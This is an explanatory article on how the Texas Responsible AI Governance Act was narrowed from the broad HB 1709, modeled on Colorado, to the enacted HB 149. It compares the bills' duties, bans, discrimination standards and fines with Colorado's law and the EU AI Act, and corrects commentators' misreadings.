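# How the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act was narrowed from a broad AI bill to a limited law

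## Background: two Texas bills with one name, and the laws they were compared with

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, is a state law on artificial intelligence that took effect on January 1, 2026. An earlier bill with the same name died without a vote. State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced both. The first, House Bill 1709, would have put duties on private companies that build or use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The second, House Bill 149, dropped nearly all of those duties, and most of its prohibitions apply only where someone intended the harm. In *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), the law firm Davis Polk called the result "a significant departure" from the original legislation.

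Because both bills have the same name, a statement about the first is easily mistaken for one about the law. Reference works don't reliably distinguish the two. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149) including consumer protection measures* (2025) puts both bills on a single timeline, as if Capriglione had just reintroduced the first one. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists HB 1709 as applying primarily to government in its entry *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which a second editor has not yet checked. That description fits HB 149 better. HB 1709's caption referred to the use of AI "by certain business entities and state agencies", and its main duties fell on the businesses.

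### The four texts

An article about TRAIGA may refer to any of four texts, and its date usually settles which.

- October 2024: Capriglione emailed a draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, to interested parties. It had no bill number. According to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, it ran to 41 pages, and he wanted comments by November 18.
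- December 23, 2024: he filed a revised version as HB 1709, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. This is the December 2024 bill. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists it as dead on June 2, 2025.
- March 14, 2025: he filed HB 149, again as Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) shows that it went the same day to the House committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency. This March 2025 bill still had a ban on political viewpoint discrimination and a right for consumers to appeal some AI decisions. Neither is in the law.
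- June 22, 2025: Gov. Greg Abbott signed HB 149 as amended, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. This is the enacted law.

### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Commentators compared Capriglione's first proposals with two other 2024 laws, one from Colorado and one from the European Union. The proposals were much closer to the Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-205. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) described it as the first comprehensive US law on high-risk AI in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the technology policy group Future of Privacy Forum.

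An AI system was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one with a material effect on a person's access to, or terms of, education, work, credit, housing, health care, insurance, legal help or essential government services. A tool that ranks job applicants would qualify, but a spell-checker used on the rejection letters would not. The act split responsibility between the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

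Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues read this as probably not imposing strict liability. An enforcer would ask whether the company had acted sensibly given the circumstances and its industry's standards. A company that had met the act's other requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

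Those other requirements were mostly to produce documents. Developers had to tell deployers what a system was for, what kind of data was used to develop it, what its limitations were and how they had tested it for bias. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment was a written review of the system's purpose, data and measured performance, its discrimination risks and the steps taken to address them, and how it was monitored once in use. The act did not prescribe a test for bias, and civil society groups objected that companies would have too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

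A deployer was to notify consumers no later than when it used the system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer was also to give them the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

None of this took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Gov. Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that lawmakers failed to agree in their regular 2025 session and, in a special session, only moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act.

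Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists requirements for technical documentation from developers, a notice to consumers when they encounter a covered system, and a plain-language account of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. It lists no impact assessments. Consumers can ask for corrections to their data and for meaningful human review. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing.

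These duties begin on January 1, 2027, though a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026). The attorney general has until the same date to adopt rules, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set the public hearing for October 26, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the October draft kept the January start. Businesses had only a nonbinding statement that the attorney general's enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

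So "the Colorado law" is now nearly as ambiguous as "TRAIGA." The first Texas bill resembled Colorado's 2024 act. The act's replacement is much less strict, but it still gives a rejected loan applicant some rights against a private lender, which the enacted Texas law does not.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into four tiers of risk, according to the European Commission's page on the regulation. The act bans practices in the top tier, which include harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring (rating people on their behavior or characteristics and treating them worse for it), untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

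The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs, rates borrowers or examines visa applications. Before such a system can go on the market, its provider has to assess and reduce its risks, use high-quality data, keep logs, write detailed documentation, inform the deployer, and arrange for human oversight. The system must also meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A third tier has only disclosure requirements, for example that a chatbot's users should know they are dealing with a machine. The act adds no rules for everything else, including spam filters and video games.

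"High-risk" is a broader category in European law than in Colorado's. It covers physical safety, so it includes AI used in robot-assisted surgery or to control critical infrastructure. Colorado's 2024 duty of care covered only discrimination.

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. An amending regulation extended the deadlines for the high-risk duties. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission now says the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. So neither model's high-risk rules apply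 in late 2026.

The Texas draft resembled the European act mainly in its list of bans. Industry Insider reported that the October draft would prohibit manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, untargeted facial recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, all of which have close counterparts in the European act. It would also have banned AI for sexual abuse material, about two years before the EU's own ban on it. The enacted law keeps a shortened list of prohibitions but not the company duties, and its ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute had this European influence in mind when he welcomed the March 2025 bill as a turn away from a "European-style regulatory approach" in Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*.

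### Disparate impact and intent

Suppose a company screens applicants with an AI tool. It approves 600 of 1,000 people from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another, so the second group's approval rate is two-thirds of the first's. No email, design note or instruction suggests that anyone intended the difference.

Lawyers call such a disproportionate harm to a protected group a disparate impact. If a law covers disparate impact, the gap between 60% and 40% is itself evidence against the company, and the company can't rebut it by showing that it had no motive to discriminate. Under an intent standard, the state must prove that the developer or deployer meant to discriminate, and the gap alone is not enough to prove that.

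Colorado's 2024 act was of the first type. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination using the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which Rice and colleagues took to cover both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact. Polis already disliked this when he signed the act, and he urged lawmakers to refocus it on intentional discrimination. Texas took roughly that approach a year later.

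Capriglione's October draft used almost the same words as Colorado's. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticized this wording in his newsletter Hyperdimensional because a business could face liability even with no evidence that anyone had meant to discriminate. He was right that intent was not required, but his claim that a plaintiff would simply need to show a differential effect overlooked the word "unlawful". The 60/40 gap would have counted only if it broke an existing discrimination law, and even then the company's duty was to use reasonable care.

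The December 2024 bill dropped the word "impact" and defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful discrimination" in violation of state or federal law. This narrowed the definition less than it appears to, because the bill did not require intent and could still have covered unintended disparities wherever existing law already made them unlawful.

The March 2025 bill introduced the intent standard. The enacted law forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and says a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The Texas attorney general would lose if he had only the approval figures. He might win if he also had a memo showing that the developer chose a variable because it would screen out the second group, and the figures would then help his case. The rule about disparate impact applies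 only "for purposes of this section", so a rejected applicant keeps any claim available under other civil rights laws.

The ban seems to add little. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* (2025), an article by the employment law firm, pointed out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, with or without AI. The legal terms are easy to confuse. Pluribus News reported that under the March 2025 bill "disparate treatment" alone would not prove intent. That is the usual legal name for deliberate discrimination, and the bill actually said "disparate impact".

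### Where the first bill came from

Capriglione chaired the Texas Legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which issued a request for information on AI in January 2024. Industry Insider reported that the October draft incorporated recommendations from the replies, including one to limit regulation to high-risk systems that could affect individual rights.

Much of the design, however, came from outside Texas. Connecticut Sen. James Maroney, a Democrat, led a working group of state lawmakers from both parties that had been developing a common approach to algorithmic discrimination. Capriglione worked closely with the group, and according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), his original proposal followed many of the main features of Maroney's Senate Bill 2. Rice and colleagues trace the Colorado act to the same Connecticut bill. The Colorado and Texas bills are therefore alike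 more because they share a source than because one was based on the other. The October draft required the same contents in an impact assessment as Colorado did, plus a description of cybersecurity measures, and both texts had a long list of exempt technologies that included even calculators and spreadsheets.

Who led the multistate effort is disputed. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that the Future of Privacy Forum had led it, and that a well-funded policy organization had produced the core of the Texas bill. He noted that the organization's members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His best evidence was that four members of the working group's steering committee had introduced strikingly similar bills within a year: Maroney, Capriglione, Sen. Robert Rodriguez in Colorado and Rep. Michelle Maldonado in Virginia.

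The sources agree that the Forum was involved, but Ball inferred that it wrote the core of the Texas bill. The Forum calls itself a "neutral facilitator" of the group, as Ball reported. Its staff credit the framework to Maroney in their brief on Colorado, and MultiState names him as the group's leader. The four similar bills are good evidence of a common source but weaker evidence of who wrote it, since the same pattern would appear if the lawmakers had each adapted Maroney's bill and the Forum had only convened the meetings. Ball conceded that he could find little about who else took part.

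## What the December 2024 bill would have required

HB 1709 would have taken effect on September 1, 2025. Besides imposing duties on companies, it would have banned certain uses of AI and created a state council that could make rules. Many people who wrote about the bill in early 2025 were partly describing the October draft, and some of the best-known claims about the bill come from that mistake.

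### Which systems and companies it covered

Suppose a landlord with several thousand apartments in Texas buys a tenant-scoring system from a software firm. The system uses each applicant's credit, rental and court records to produce a score from 0 to 100. Leasing staff also look at income and references, but the score counts most. An applicant scores 41, and the landlord turns her down.

Under Capriglione's bill, this refusal would have been a consequential decision because housing was one of the thirteen areas the bill listed. Eight of those areas were also in Colorado's act. The other five were criminal justice, home utilities, transportation, elections and "constitutionally protected services or products". The bill did not explain that last entry, but the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business-aligned group, took it to mean guns.

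Most of the duties would have applied only to high-risk systems, defined as those that were a "substantial factor" in such a decision. The score would have met that test only if the landlord considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. If the landlord had put income first and the score second, most of the bill would not have applied to the system, even if the score tipped the decision. Colorado's 2024 act used the same term, but it required only that an AI output assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

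Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, quoted a supporter, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought this test was far too weak. Scherer said companies could avoid the law by assigning a human to "rubber-stamp" the system's recommendations. The attorney general could have argued that a rubber stamp carries no weight, but he would have had to prove how the landlord really made its decisions.

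Opponents gave the "substantial factor" test little weight. Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* warned that the bill could reach any AI tool in these sectors "regardless of its actual influence on decision-making", which described the October draft much better than the December bill. In Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts wrongly called the definitions circular, since the list of consequential decisions did not depend on the meaning of "substantial factor". His complaint that the bill gave no guidance on applying the test was stronger, because a leasing manager who reads a score, a pay stub and two references may not know which of them weighed most.

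In Hyperdimensional, Ball welcomed the new test but argued that it still covered mundane software. He listed seven uses of AI in hiring, from drafting the job description to setting the salary, and said each would need its own impact assessment because each involved some small decision. His reading is plausible for a filter that chooses which résumés a recruiter sees, but doubtful for a job description, which seldom has a material effect on whether a particular person gets the job.

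The bill did not clearly cover hiring. A consequential decision had to affect a "consumer", which HB 1709 defined as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, excluding anyone acting in an employment context. The apartment hunter fits that definition, but a job applicant arguably doesn't, even though employment was on the list of consequential decisions. A court might have read the exclusion narrowly so that the employment entry still had some effect. Ball, Reason Foundation and K&L Gates' *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers* (2025) all assumed that the bill covered hiring.

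The bill exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, but the landlord in the example is too big to qualify. Ball put the cutoff very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue, though it varies by industry. The exemption covered the whole chapter, so even the bans would not have applied to small companies. Larger companies would have had to comply wherever they were based if they did business in Texas or Texans used their products.

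### Duties of the developer, distributor and deployer

The bill would have required the software firm, as developer, to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as in Colorado's act. Before supplying the system, the firm would have had to give the landlord a written High-Risk Report. The report would have covered the system's proper and improper uses, its known limitations and discrimination risks, the type of data used to build it and the checks on that data. It would also have included results for accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security, using measures from a federal guide to generative AI, even though a tenant score generates no text or images. After a substantial modification, the firm would have had 30 days to give the landlord updated information.

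If the firm had reason to believe that the system broke the bill's rules, it would have had to correct the problem immediately, recalling the system if necessary. If it knew or should have known that the system posed a risk of discrimination, it would have had to investigate and write to the attorney general. Read literally, this could have required almost every developer to write to the attorney general, since the High-Risk Report had to list such risks anyway.

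The bill would also have required developers to keep detailed records of the data they used to train generative AI. Roberts thought this highly burdensome for language models that learn from trillions of data points, and Meyer noted that the EU requires only summaries. Transparency Coalition's *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025), an advocacy group's defense of the bill, called the requirement normal record-keeping that would help expose companies that train on Texas artists' work without permission. The group probably overestimated this benefit, because the bill did not require developers to publish the records.

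A distributor was anyone, other than the developer, who made a system commercially available, such as a reseller or, in Ball's reading, a cloud provider. Distributors would have owed the same reasonable care, and would have had to withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system as soon as they had reason to know of any violation. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) said Texas would be the first state to put a duty of care on distributors.

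The landlord, as deployer, had to adopt a risk management policy before using the score. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. It did not have to file the assessment with the state, but the attorney general could demand to see it. The landlord had to keep the assessment for at least three years after it stopped using the system. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law would count if it was similar enough. The bill left a large gap, because a company that built its own system did not need an assessment unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. A landlord with an in-house score would therefore not have had to write one.

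The bill required notice only for systems "intended to interact with consumers", so what a rental applicant was told would have depended on how she applied. If she typed her details into an online form run by the scoring system, the landlord would have had to tell her, beforehand or at the time, that she was dealing with AI, what it was for, which factors it would use, and how people and software shared the decision. If a leasing agent ran the score in a back office, the landlord could have argued that the bill didn't require notice.

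After the refusal, she could appeal and ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applied to decisions "made by" a high-risk system that harmed a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the bill did not specify whether losing an apartment counted as such harm. It also did not set a deadline, name anyone to hear the appeal or require a human to review the case again. TCJL suspected that the provision was a placeholder.

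A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the affected consumers and a state authority as soon as practicable. The authority could be the attorney general, the new council or the agency that regulated the deployer's industry.

### Banned uses

The December bill banned six uses of AI:

- manipulating people in ways that impair their ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm;
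- social scoring;
- identifying specific people with systems built from biometric data and images gathered from public sources;
- inferring traits such as race, sex or political opinions from biometric data;
- exploiting characteristics such as age, disability or economic situation to distort someone's behavior harmfully;
- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

Roberts objected that the bill penalized the use of AI rather than the harm, because a company could still carry out social scoring without AI. A worse problem was that the ban covered any system that classified people by their social behavior or personal characteristics in order to produce a "social score or similar categorical estimation or valuation". Tenant scores and credit scores come close to that description. The bill elsewhere treated AI in housing and lending as lawful but high-risk, so a court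 would probably not have applied the ban to these scores, but a landlord's lawyers would still have had to worry about it.

Reason Foundation worried that the ban would affect biometric security checks, such as logging in to a bank with one's face. The ban would have applied to such a login only if the developer had built the system with images from the web or another public source.

### Enforcement and the new council

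If the landlord's annual assessment had found that the score rejected one ethnic group far more often than others, and the landlord's lawyers had concluded that this violated housing law, the landlord would have had to stop using the score immediately, tell the software firm and send out the notices.

If the landlord carried on instead, the attorney general would have had to give it 30 days' written notice before suing. He could not have sued if the landlord fixed the violation by then and sent him a statement documenting the fix. The bill did not specify whether the landlord had to offer the rejected applicant an apartment or only correct the score. The applicant could have complained through the attorney general's website, but she could not have sued under the bill or received any of the fines.

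The bill would have fined a landlord $50,000 to $100,000 for an ordinary violation that the landlord failed to cure. The fine for a banned use, or for a violation that could not be cured, was $80,000 to $200,000. A company that stayed in violation also faced $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so 200 unlawful refusals might have been one violation or 200. The Transparency Coalition defended the amounts by arguing that Meta, Microsoft and Google could write off anything smaller. By that reasoning, even a $200,000 fine would have little effect on them unless it applied to many violations.

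Ball calculated that an employer that failed to write assessments for the seven hiring tools in his example could owe between $350,000 and $1.4 million. The upper figure uses the $200,000 maximum for banned uses and incurable violations. An employer could readily cure a missing assessment by writing it, so the realistic maximum was $700,000 plus any daily fines. The employer would owe this only if it failed to cure the violations within 30 days.

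Ball also called the proposed Texas Artificial Intelligence Council the most powerful AI regulator in America. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House would have chosen its eight voting members, and two legislators would have served as nonvoting members. The council could have adopted rules "necessary to administer its duties", including standards for ethical AI development and deployment. Ball read this as a power to make binding rules for the whole industry, which the wording allows. But the council's listed duties were mainly to study, investigate, advise state agencies and recommend changes in the law, and the bill's fines applied to a different chapter from the one that governed the council. Its power over private companies would therefore have depended on how a court read the sentence on rulemaking.

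### Changes from the October draft

The two texts have the same structure and much of the same wording, but Capriglione changed many of the provisions that mattered most to companies.

| Provision | October 2024 draft | HB 1709, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in a high-risk decision | "Contributing factor", considered alone or with other criteria | Heaviest single factor |
| Protected people | Any Texas resident | Residents acting in an individual or household context |
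| Algorithmic discrimination | "Unlawful differential treatment or impact" | "Unlawful discrimination" |
| Impact assessment | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Trained human oversight of decisions | Required | No requirement |
| Deployer's report of discrimination | Within 10 days, even if only likely | As soon as practicable, once it has happened |
| Inferring emotions without consent | Banned, as was the mere capability | No ban |
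| Lawsuits by individuals | Allowed over banned uses, without damages | None |
| Fine for an ordinary uncured violation | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Fine for a banned use or incurable violation | $40,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Daily fine | $1,000 to $20,000 | $2,000 to $40,000 |

The December bill applied to fewer systems and required less of deployers than the October draft, but its fines were much higher. Every business group that commented on the draft had asked for the private right to sue to be removed, and TCJL was pleased that it was. TCJL wrongly added that the consumer appeal had replaced that right, when the October draft already had both.

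Law firms and commentators kept describing the old text after the bill was filed. K&L Gates told employers in January 2025 that HB 1709 required semiannual assessments and human oversight. Fisher Phillips' *Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation* (2025) repeated the semiannual interval on February 17, eight weeks after Capriglione had filed a bill that required annual assessments. Orrick and Reason Foundation warned of private lawsuits and limits on emotion recognition, and Roberts also listed emotion recognition among the bans. Most of these errors made the bill look stricter than it was. TCJL's summary made it look stricter in one respect, by including the deleted ban on emotion recognition, and more lenient in another, by giving the old fines of $5,000 to $10,000.

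### The claim that it would outlaw GPT-4o

In Hyperdimensional, Ball fairly criticized the October draft for banning any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without their express consent, whatever the system was for. Language models can do this from text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o could also do it from a face or a voice. A second provision banned systems capable of inferring sensitive traits from biometric data, so it would have been illegal for GPT-4o to infer from Ball's voice that he was a man. Ball concluded that the draft seemed to ban at least one leading model by accident.

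HB 1709 did not ban inferring emotions, and its ban on inferring sensitive traits covered only systems built or used for that "specific purpose". Ball's January essay did not repeat the claim that the bill could outlaw GPT-4o, but Meyer's article did six days later, attributing the warning to critics.

The December bill kept the word "capable" in one provision, which banned any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images. Read literally, that includes every image generator whose safeguards a determined user can defeat. Scherer thought the provision raised free-speech concerns. Critics could have used it to make a decent case that HB 1709 accidentally banned mainstream AI models, but that was not the argument Ball had made.

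### How European it was

Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024) named both Colorado and the EU as models for the October draft, which was more accurate than the descriptions by Capriglione, Roberts and Ball. Capriglione called the draft a "uniquely Texan framework", according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. Roberts wrote that HB 1709 was modeled on the EU AI Act, and Ball called it a great example of the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European rules to other countries.

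Apart from the bans, the part of the bill closest to European law was the consumer's right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The Texas sentence lists the same three grounds as the EU text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* (health, safety and fundamental rights) and ends in nearly the same way. But the duties that would have taken up most of a company's time followed Colorado's act, including its presumption in favor of companies that complied.

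HB 1709 was weaker than both the EU and Colorado laws on two points. It required the AI output to be the heaviest factor, which neither of them did, and it had no equivalent of the EU's human oversight or Colorado's human review on appeal. It also lacked the EU's standards that a system must meet before sale. Scherer's judgment that the bill was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the European act is right overall, though the bill's training-data records and social scoring ban went further.

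HB 1709 is better described as "sweeping" than as "European". Orrick expected it to be the most expansive state AI regulation if it passed, and it probably would have been, judging by the number of duties it imposed and the kinds of company it covered. But it would have left out many of the systems that Colorado's act covered, because it required a system to be the heaviest factor in a decision.

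### Liability without intent, and whether the bill was redundant

In January Ball repeated his objection to liability without intent. He called the December bill's new definition "a positive step" but said that courts had long accepted claims based on disparate impact, so the duty of reasonable care would still expose companies to them. He added that the paperwork made sense only if the bill covered unintentional discrimination, since nobody needs an impact assessment to find out whether they are discriminating on purpose.

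The bill covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. It did not explain whether the defenses available under existing laws would still apply, or how far a developer was liable for a disparity that appeared only in one landlord's buildings. Ball also included Austin's own protected classes, such as source of income, but the bill's definition mentioned only state and federal law. It probably would not have covered a score that marked down applicants for their source of income unless a state or federal law protected them.

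Other critics thought the bill unnecessary. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that it would add a third layer to state and federal discrimination laws that already apply to AI. The trade group NetChoice had called the October draft "a good start" but made a similar point in *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*.

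The Transparency Coalition answered that current laws focus on intentional discrimination, while an algorithm can do serious harm without intent. If that was right, HB 1709 would not have closed the gap, because its definition of discrimination covered only what those laws already prohibited. The Coalition also said the bill would protect people with a rural ZIP code or a certain credit score, though neither is itself a protected class. Its stronger argument was about procedure. A tenant who suspects discrimination usually can't see how the score works, and the bill would have required the landlord to examine the score and, if the tenant asked, explain its role.

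Capriglione himself focused more on timing and business, arguing that lawmakers should not wait 30 years to act, as they had with data privacy, and that rules would give investors certainty. He said that more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed to the draft. In his press release for HB 1709, described in Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence*, he also promised that AI used for content moderation would be transparent and unbiased. The bill put no such duty on platforms and only required the council to investigate tools designed to censor users or competitors.

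Texas Scorecard reported that in November 2024, before he filed the bill, Capriglione told a panel it was hard to write one everybody liked because people's red lines contradicted one another. By mid-February, Fisher Phillips put the chance of HB 1709 passing in its current form below 50%, with Texas Republican leaders divided over how to regulate AI without slowing business growth.

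## How the duties were removed, and what the enacted law does

HB 1709 never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. On March 14, 2025, the deadline for filing bills, Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which left out almost everything HB 1709 would have required of companies. Within six weeks, the House also removed a consumer's right to appeal and a new ban on political viewpoint discrimination.

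### The March rewrite

Capriglione's new bill had no high-risk category. It no longer required developers to write reports for their customers or deployers to write impact assessments. The council could not issue rules or binding guidance. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification now applied only to government bodies. The largest fines stayed the same, but the fine for an ordinary uncured violation fell from at least $50,000 to between $10,000 and $12,000, and the cure period doubled to 60 days.

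The bill was broader than HB 1709 in some ways. Pluribus News noted that it had no general exemption for small businesses. It banned AI intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime, and barred online services from using AI to remove, restrict or demonetize users because of their political speech.

Capriglione seems to have finished the text in a hurry. It defined "personal data" twice, and it defined "sensitive personal attribute" but never used the term in a rule. The numbering of the prohibitions skipped four sections, and a sentence limiting the council's duties broke off at a comma.

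### Amendments and votes

| Provision | Filed March 14 | House committee, April 2 | House, April 23 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's right to appeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on political viewpoint discrimination | Yes | Yes, reworded | No | No |
| Ban on impairing constitutional rights | No | No | If that is the "sole intent" | Same, but creates no new rights |
| Ban on sexual chatbots that pose as children | No | No | If "capable" of it | If they do it |
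| Health-care disclosure | Allowed in patient forms | Allowed in patient forms | Allowed in patient forms | Required of the provider |
| Council members | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Capriglione chaired the committee that took up the bill. TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee* reported that the members unanimously approved a substitute. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* lists, among the provisions the substitute omitted, the consumer's rights to an appeal and an explanation, which had been in the bill for less than three weeks.

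The committee kept the viewpoint ban but exempted speech that broke a developer's or deployer's published terms of service. A platform could have avoided much of the ban by writing terms against whatever it wanted to remove. The version of Capriglione's bill that the House passed on April 23 had no viewpoint ban. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists only two House floor amendments, both by Capriglione, so he evidently removed his own provision. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University had told Pluribus News in March that the Supreme Court had more or less rejected such rules.

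The Senate changed the bill again. A committee voted 11–0 for a substitute for Capriglione's bill that broadened the definition of AI, protected banks that comply with banking law, and required health-care providers to disclose their use of AI. On the floor, Sen. Charles Schwertner added exemptions for hospital districts and higher education, according to TCAI's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025).

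The House had passed its version 146–3. The Senate passed the amended bill 31–0 on May 23, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17 on May 30. House opposition had grown, though the Senate had added few requirements for private companies outside health care.

### Why Capriglione dropped the duties

Capriglione and his staff described the rewrite as a response to comments. Spencer Ward, who ran the legislature's technology caucus, told Pluribus News that the new bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input." *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Capriglione as saying after the signing, "We didn't want to be overburdensome." He also mentioned listening to industry. Neither man said in those remarks which objections had mattered most.

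The tech industry called HB 1709 too broad and burdensome, the Texas Tribune reports. A coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* warned that the original draft would drive investment away. Fellow Republicans also found the language borrowed from Colorado too restrictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). Their opposition was probably the most serious, because Republicans controlled both chambers.

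Pluribus News also wrote that the Trump administration's relatively hands-off approach had given the critics' arguments more weight. The timing fits, since Capriglione filed HB 1709 four weeks before Trump took office and HB 149 about eight weeks after. But this was the outlet's inference, and neither Ward nor Capriglione gave it as a reason in the remarks above.

Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that lawmakers might have scaled the bill back to persuade Congress not to block state AI laws. Capriglione said that he had filed the bill and done most of the work on it before the idea of blocking state laws came up in Congress, so Brown's theory could explain only the late amendments.

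The veto of a similar bill in Virginia also came too late to have caused Capriglione to remove the duties. When Pluribus News reported on HB 149's filing, the Virginia bill was still awaiting Gov. Glenn Youngkin's decision. Czerniawski (2025), testifying for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity on March 26, told Capriglione's committee that Youngkin had "just vetoed" the bill. The veto might have discouraged Texas lawmakers from restoring the duties.

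MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) fairly called the result a victory for industry groups worried about compliance costs, but free-market groups disagreed about the bill. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the March hearing shows the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation in favor and Americans for Prosperity against. The Texas Association of Business and the tech trade group TechNet testified without taking a side.

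The R Street Institute's position changed most visibly. In March, Adam Thierer wrote that the new version "sheds the most heavy-handed elements" of the old one, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Virginia Gov. Vetoes AI Bias Bill, Citing Industry Impact*. His main reservation was about the bill's content moderation rules. The House removed those rules in April, but R Street still urged Abbott to veto the bill. Bloomberg Law summarized the argument for a veto as a concern that the law would hinder AI development.

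After the final vote, Thierer acknowledged in Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* that the bill had improved, but he still considered it "excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech". He said Congress was better placed to deal with such issues and predicted a court challenge.

These positions are compatible. In March Thierer was comparing HB 149 with HB 1709, but by June the alternative to signing HB 149 was no law at all, and Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. His complaint about speech is harder to understand, because the rules he had objected to were gone and the remaining restrictions on what AI systems produce all required some form of intent.

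### Rules for government bodies

The version of Capriglione's bill that Abbott signed has three rules specifically for government:

- An agency that offers the public an AI system to interact with, such as a benefits chatbot, must tell people that it is AI, even if this is obvious.
- A government body may not use AI to give people social scores that could lead to unjustified treatment, treatment in an unrelated context, or a violation of their rights.
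- A government body may not use AI to identify specific people from biometric data or publicly available images without their consent, if gathering the material would infringe their legal rights.

Because of the last condition, this rule does not stop a police department from gathering images for a face search if it could already do so lawfully.

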